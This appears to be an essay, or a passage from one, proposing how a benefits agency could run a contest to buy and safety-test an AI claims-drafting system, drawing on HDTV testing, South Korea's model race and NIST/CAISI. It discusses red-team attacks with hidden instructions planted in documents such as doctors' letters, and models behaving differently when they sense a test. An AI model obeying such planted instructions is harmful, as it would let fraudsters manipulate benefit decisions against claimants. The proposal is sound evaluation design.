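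In the television tests, viewers compared every picture with a studio reference. For claims, the reference would be the decision of experienced caseworkers. Two caseworkers would decide each test claim separately, and a third would settle disagreements. If the third thought the rules allowed either answer, the laboratory would leave the claim out of the score. Caseworkers have biases, and a system that copied those biases would score well. The laboratory could check for this with pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name or nationality, which a fair system would treat alike.

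A narrow trial shows little about how the same model would behave in a hospital or a bank. NIST's *FAQs* similarly warn that results from its testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation, may not carry over to new tasks. A buyer who needs a model for one job can accept that limit, but the agency should not let the winning company advertise its model as the safest AI.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, says its USAi platform already lets employees try AI models before making procurement decisions. In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the center will help develop guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. GSA also expects hands-on testing within real federal workflows. Neither body announced a contest between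 vendors, but their guidelines could supply much of what such a contest would need.

### Who may enter, and with what

Television companies had to submit a working system for the FCC's tests. Any AI developer can do the same, but its system may change from week to week. Each entrant would therefore submit one fixed version of its whole system, including the model, its standing instructions, filters and tools, and the contract would cover only that version.

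A small mathematics trial shows how this can work. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and ran every system themselves. They copied each entrant's code onto a fresh computer and gave it 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. The code still sent requests to models on the developers' servers, which the organizers did not control. A government could go further and require a copy of each model on computers it controls.

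Besides sending requests, the testers would need to see complete records of what each system did and to switch off its filters to find out what the model does without them. Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets. NIST says it will protect the models submitted to its own program as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material. South Korea's ten expert reviewers read the teams' training logs, so some developers will open their records when the prize is large enough.

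Entrants would also have to disclose any training on benefit claims or on public tests that resemble the trial. An entrant that made a false statement would lose the contract. Developers can make honest mistakes about what they trained on, as Anthropic did about its puzzle data, so the disclosure would only supplement tests that no entrant could have seen.

Entry rules can eliminate a competitor regardless of its scores. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the Korean ministry disqualified Naver Cloud in the first round for failing its originality requirement. Naver had used open-source components for processing video and sound without retraining them from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily, only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. The ministry announced the disqualification together with the scores,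 after Naver had built a model and the experts had reviewed it. The benefits agency should rule on eligibility before testing starts and give entrants time to appeal.

Late entries were contentious in the television process, as the COFDM dispute showed. NIST avoids this problem by accepting models continuously, first come, first served. That suits a public scoreboard, but a buyer must eventually choose, and continuous entry would let later companies learn from earlier results. The agency could set one closing date and promise another round within a year.

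### Tests that no entrant has seen

The television laboratories could reuse their test pictures, but an AI model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. A neutral laboratory would therefore write roughly 4,000 fictional claims, use half in the trial and keep half for later. The claims would resemble real ones without exposing anyone's medical records.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. Abouzaid and colleagues dealt with this when screening their problems by using only services that promised to retain no data, which ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

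New questions can also measure the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from a well-known set of 1,000 logic puzzles about which animals fear which. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups matched the answers, with one made up entirely of "sheep" puzzles and another almost entirely of "wolf" puzzles. The scores partly reflected which animal a model tended to name. The benefits laboratory could look for such patterns by trying its claims on older models that are not in the contest. It would also check whether models that do well overall tend to get each claim right, and inspect the claims where they do not.

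Researchers disagree about how much of a test to publish. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes running AI tests like supervised exams, with questions kept fully secret until use. Examiners would first publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Outsiders could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had swapped a question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes publishing each question and each model's answer by default, because an average score hides faults like the one in the animal puzzles.

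The two proposals overlap, since the first would give researchers the questions that examiners have retired, and the second accepts secret test sets, restricted access and delayed release. The benefits agency could publish a hash of the claims before testing, release the used claims and every system's answers after the award, and never score anyone on those claims again. The laboratory would then have to keep writing new ones.

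### Gates and weights

Unlike the television planners, the benefits agency would set weights and minimum scores, called gates, in advance. A system would have to pass every gate however well it scored on other measures, while the weights would let a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on another.

| Safety measure (out of 100) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids wrong refusals | 90 | 75 |
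| Resists hidden instructions | 60 | 85 |
| Stays within its permissions | 80 | 78 |
| Score with equal weights | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Score with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 |
| Result with a gate of 70 on each measure | Fails | Passes |

System B wins if the agency weights the three measures equally, but A wins if wrong refusals get 60 percent of the weight. If the other two measures split the rest equally, A leads whenever wrong refusals count for more than about 43 percent. Both choices are easy to defend, since wrong refusals hurt the most vulnerable people and hidden instructions invite fraud.

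A gate of 70 removes A whatever the weights, because A scored 60 on hidden instructions. This seems right for a benefits office, since a fraudster who learns that a sentence hidden in a doctor's letter works four times in ten can keep sending letters until one succeeds, however well A treats honest claimants.

The level of the gate matters as much as the weights. A gate of 60 lets both systems through and leaves the choice to the weights. A gate above 60 and up to 75 leaves only B, and a gate of 76 eliminates both. Someone who had already seen the scores could therefore get A, B or no winner by picking a reasonable-sounding number. To prevent this, the benefits agency would publish its gates and weights before entries closed. The television committee sent the FCC its proposed selection process in January 1992, six months after the first system reached the laboratory.

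One drawback of gates is that a system scoring 69, 99 and 99 would fail while one scoring 70, 70 and 70 passed. Chance can also decide whether a system near the line passes. If B's score of 75 on wrong refusals came from 400 claims, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 71 to 79, but with 100 claims it would run from about 67 to 83. The agency has to say whether the score or the bottom of the interval must clear the gate. Using the bottom puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right when claimants bear the risk, but only if the laboratory tests enough claims for a good system to pass. The agency should also set few gates, and only for harms it would not accept in exchange for any other benefit.

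South Korea's second round shows how much weights matter. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists every team's points.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

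The ministry cut Motif even though the startup had done well on global benchmarks (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). If benchmarks had counted for 55 points or more, with experts and users sharing the rest in the same proportion, Motif would have survived and LG would have been eliminated. At 68 points or more, Motif would have come first. The ministry had discussed the criteria with the teams several times, and said that none objected to the final version before the evaluation. The result is therefore hard to call rigged, although a different reasonable weighting would have changed it.

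### Comparing the systems that pass

Testing television systems one at a time was slow. According to Flaherty, only three of the five high-definition systems had finished their laboratory measurements by the spring of 1992. The benefits laboratory could run copies of every AI system on the same day, so no entrant would gain from going last.

Every system would also handle the same claims, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Suppose that C drafts the right decision on 900 of 1,000 claims and D on 880. If they had worked on separate sets of claims, the 2-point gap would have a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose they worked on the same claims, and both systems failed on 80, only C failed on 20 and only D failed on 40. Only the last 60 claims help show which system is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 40 would happen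 only about 1 percent of the time. Measuring the gap as precisely with separate sets would take about 3,300 claims for each system.

The agency would calculate how many claims it needed to detect rare failures and small differences, announce that number before the trial, and not stop early when a favorite was ahead. If testers checked the results after each fifth of the claims and stopped as soon as one system looked significantly better, they would declare a winner between two equally good systems about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

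Some questions need human judgment, such as whether a letter to a claimant is misleading. The graders would not be told which system wrote each letter. Abouzaid and colleagues gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and had at least two expert referees judge it. Graders may still recognize a model by its style, so the laboratory can put every letter into one format and, at the end, ask the graders to guess which company's system wrote each one. If they guess better than chance, the grading was not blind and the laboratory should report that.

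Every trial should also expect technical faults. In the mathematics trial, a fault left one system with no answer to a problem, another system answered the same problem on a retry, and a third team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run. To avoid a dispute like the one over Wiley's decision to give a television company a second chance, the benefits agency would set the same number of retries for every entrant in advance.

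The trial also needs a rule on spending. The organizers of the mathematics trial set no limit on computing, so the systems cost from $117 to $4,799 to run, and the ranking is partly a comparison of budgets. CAISI gave every model the same budget and surrounding software on its hacking and programming tests. It noted that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such settings. The benefits agency could cap spending on each claim at what it expects to pay in real use.

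The laboratory would first run one fixed set of hidden instructions against every system, so that results can be compared attack by attack. Attack teams would then spend the same number of hours on each system, taking the systems in random order because teams get better with practice. Equal hours can understate the danger of a model that people can download, since real attackers can study their own copy at leisure. The teams should have the same advantage when they attack such a model.

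Entrants would also attack each other's systems, as the designers of rival encryption methods did, whereas television engineers could only question each other's designs. An AI company that attacks a rival might flood the laboratory with trivial findings, keep the best attacks for its own use, or agree with the rival that both will hold back. The laboratory would count only attacks it can reproduce and pay for each serious one. Its own attack teams would guard against agreements to hold back.

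### A limited field stage

The organizers of the television tests sent only the best system to Charlotte for field tests. The agency could field-test the best two, since field tests may reverse a narrow result. Users may rank systems differently from benchmarks, as in South Korea, where Motif had the highest benchmark score and the lowest user score. The ministry's users were 49 professionals, including people from AI startups, and 185 members of the public, and the two groups preferred different models.

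For the first month, each agent would draft decisions on real claims, but the agency would not send the drafts, and caseworkers would decide the same claims as usual. This exposes claimants to no risk, and because the claims are real, a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. If a system performs clearly worse in this stage than in the laboratory, the agency should find out why before going further.

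This stage cannot show how caseworkers would handle the drafts, which they might approve without reading. Over the next two months, two offices would use the agents on randomly chosen claims, and the agency would include a few deliberately wrong drafts. If caseworkers caught only half of the planted errors, the agency would learn, before relying on human approval, that it is a weaker safeguard than assumed. An extra reviewer would correct the planted errors before any letter went out.

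The strongest objection concerns consent, since people who claim disability benefits cannot apply to another agency instead. The agency could tell them about the trial, let them choose an ordinary review without delaying their claim, and have a person decide every refusal from the file without seeing the draft. It would also publish the conditions that would end the field stage, such as a single leak of another person's records.

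A three-month field stage in two offices will still miss rare failures and unusual claimants, much as tests in ten homes around Charlotte gave television engineers little information about city apartments. The agency should choose one office that it expects to be difficult, perhaps one where many claimants write in a second language.

### Publishing reasons, or choosing nobody

South Korea at first published less than the television committee had. On August 18 the ministry named only the teams that had advanced. It explained that naming the leaders in the first round had brought them more recognition than their scores justified and had risked stigmatizing the other teams. Park (2026) complained that readers could not check why the remaining teams had advanced. Two days later the ministry released the top score in each category. Kim (2026) reported that it released the full results on August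 27, after Motif had asked for the details and the other teams had agreed.

The ministry's worry about stigma was fair, but partial disclosure made things worse, because people become suspicious of what is withheld when public money is at stake. The benefits agency would tell entrants from the start that it will publish every score. NIST (2026) plans to do so in its own program, naming each model and giving its scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST also says that its reports do not endorse any product. An agency that is buying a system cannot say that, so it owes the public written reasons for its choice as well as the scores.

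Results about attacks need more care. The agency could publish how many attacks succeeded against each system, how much harm they could have done, and how many hours they took. It would give the instructions for each successful attack to the system's developer at once and withhold them from everyone else for perhaps 90 days, or longer if the same attack works on other companies' systems. So that outsiders would not have to rely on the agency's count alone, a few independent reviewers, including one chosen by each entrant, could rerun a random sample of the attacks under a confidentiality agreement.

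The agency must also be able to reject every system, as the Advisory Committee did in 1993. The pressure to pick a winner will be strong after months of spending and announcements, so the agency should state in the rules beforehand that the existing manual process continues if no system passes the gates. After the 1993 decision, the television companies could combine their designs, but the benefits agency would have to send each developer a list of faults and set a date for another round.

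The agency also needs a rule for ties. If two systems score within a margin announced beforehand, it could choose on price or buy from both. Managing two suppliers would cost more, but the agency could switch to the other if one failed.

### After each update

The television committee approved improvements before anyone had tested them. This would be unsafe for AI because retraining can have unplanned effects, so the tested version would stay in use until its replacement passed.

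A small update, such as a change to a filter, would go through all the gates again on claims from the reserve. A new model would repeat the full laboratory stage alongside the old one, on the same claims, so that the agency could see what got worse as well as what improved. The agency would allow perhaps four retests a year, because each one uses up secret claims and a developer with unlimited retests would gradually learn what they contain.

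Freezing a system would leave known security holes open, so the agency would let a developer make urgent repairs at once and test each patch within days. It could also switch the agent off in the meantime, which is easier if caseworkers still know how to do the job without it.

### Who tests, who pays and how long it takes

Recent proposals differ on who should decide whether an AI system can be used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would eventually let regulators decide whether a high-risk model may be deployed, based on tests by independent bodies. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) would have defense and intelligence agencies apply their existing testing procedures to the models they use. The benefits trial is closer to the second approach, because an agency can refuse to buy a system without a new law. The trial's weakness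 is that a rejected system can still be sold to everyone else.

Existing procedures are quick to use, but an agency that wants a product to work is a poor judge of it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centers would make the tester more independent of the buyer. A private company could also write the tests, as Scale AI did for the government's chemistry benchmark. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any field the government chose. But Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so Scale should not write the tests for a trial that Meta enters. The agency's contract with any laboratory would have to prohibit such ties.

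Like the television laboratories, Abouzaid and colleagues took industry money. They asked for donations from the companies whose systems they considered testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic donated. They spent the money on creating problems and grading answers, not on paying the editors who made the final decisions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems promised not to work for AI companies from March to September. These are sensible rules for a charity, but a government can afford to pay for its own trial. It could still charge every entrant a modest fee to discourage frivolous entries, and waive it for small companies.

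The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of the laboratory stage for five entrants. The hours and wages are assumptions. The computing figure is based on the cheapest system in the mathematics trial, which cost about $12 a problem.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 4,000 claims | 3 hours each at $60 an hour | $720,000 |
| Reference decisions | Two caseworkers, 1 hour each per claim | $480,000 |
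| Attack teams | 400 hours per system at $200 an hour | $400,000 |
| Blind grading | 500 records per system, two graders, half an hour each | $150,000 |
| Computing | 2,000 claims per system at $12 a claim | $120,000 |
| Total | | about $1.9 million |

Computing alone would cost $4.8 million at $480 a claim, the rate of the most expensive mathematics system, but a benefit claim should need far less work than a research-level proof. The field stage, management and rewards for attacks would add to the total. Most of the money would go to people, and the whole trial would probably cost a few million dollars, compared with more than $22 million for the Advanced Television Test Center.

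Writing the claims would also take the most time. The first chemistry benchmark from Scale's partnership with the government appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement, though they may not have worked on it throughout. Collecting and checking the ten problems for the mathematics trial took from March to May. Six months for 4,000 claims is therefore optimistic unless the agency can adapt old cases.

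Testing is much faster. The mathematics organizers ran and graded four systems in 12 days, and CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on May 1. The benefits laboratory might need six weeks to give its attack teams enough time. If field trials took three months, and giving reasons and hearing appeals took one more, the agency would decide about five and a half months after entries closed. A developer that released a new model every ten weeks, as Anthropic has recently, could have replaced its entry twice by then.

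The agency can reduce that problem by changing the order of work. It would finish the claims, gates and weights before it stopped accepting entries, so that no system became outdated while the laboratory was still writing questions. It could also test each system's successor in the laboratory while the original was in field tests. If the successor passed every gate and did at least as well as the original on the same claims, the agency could buy the newer version after a shorter field test.
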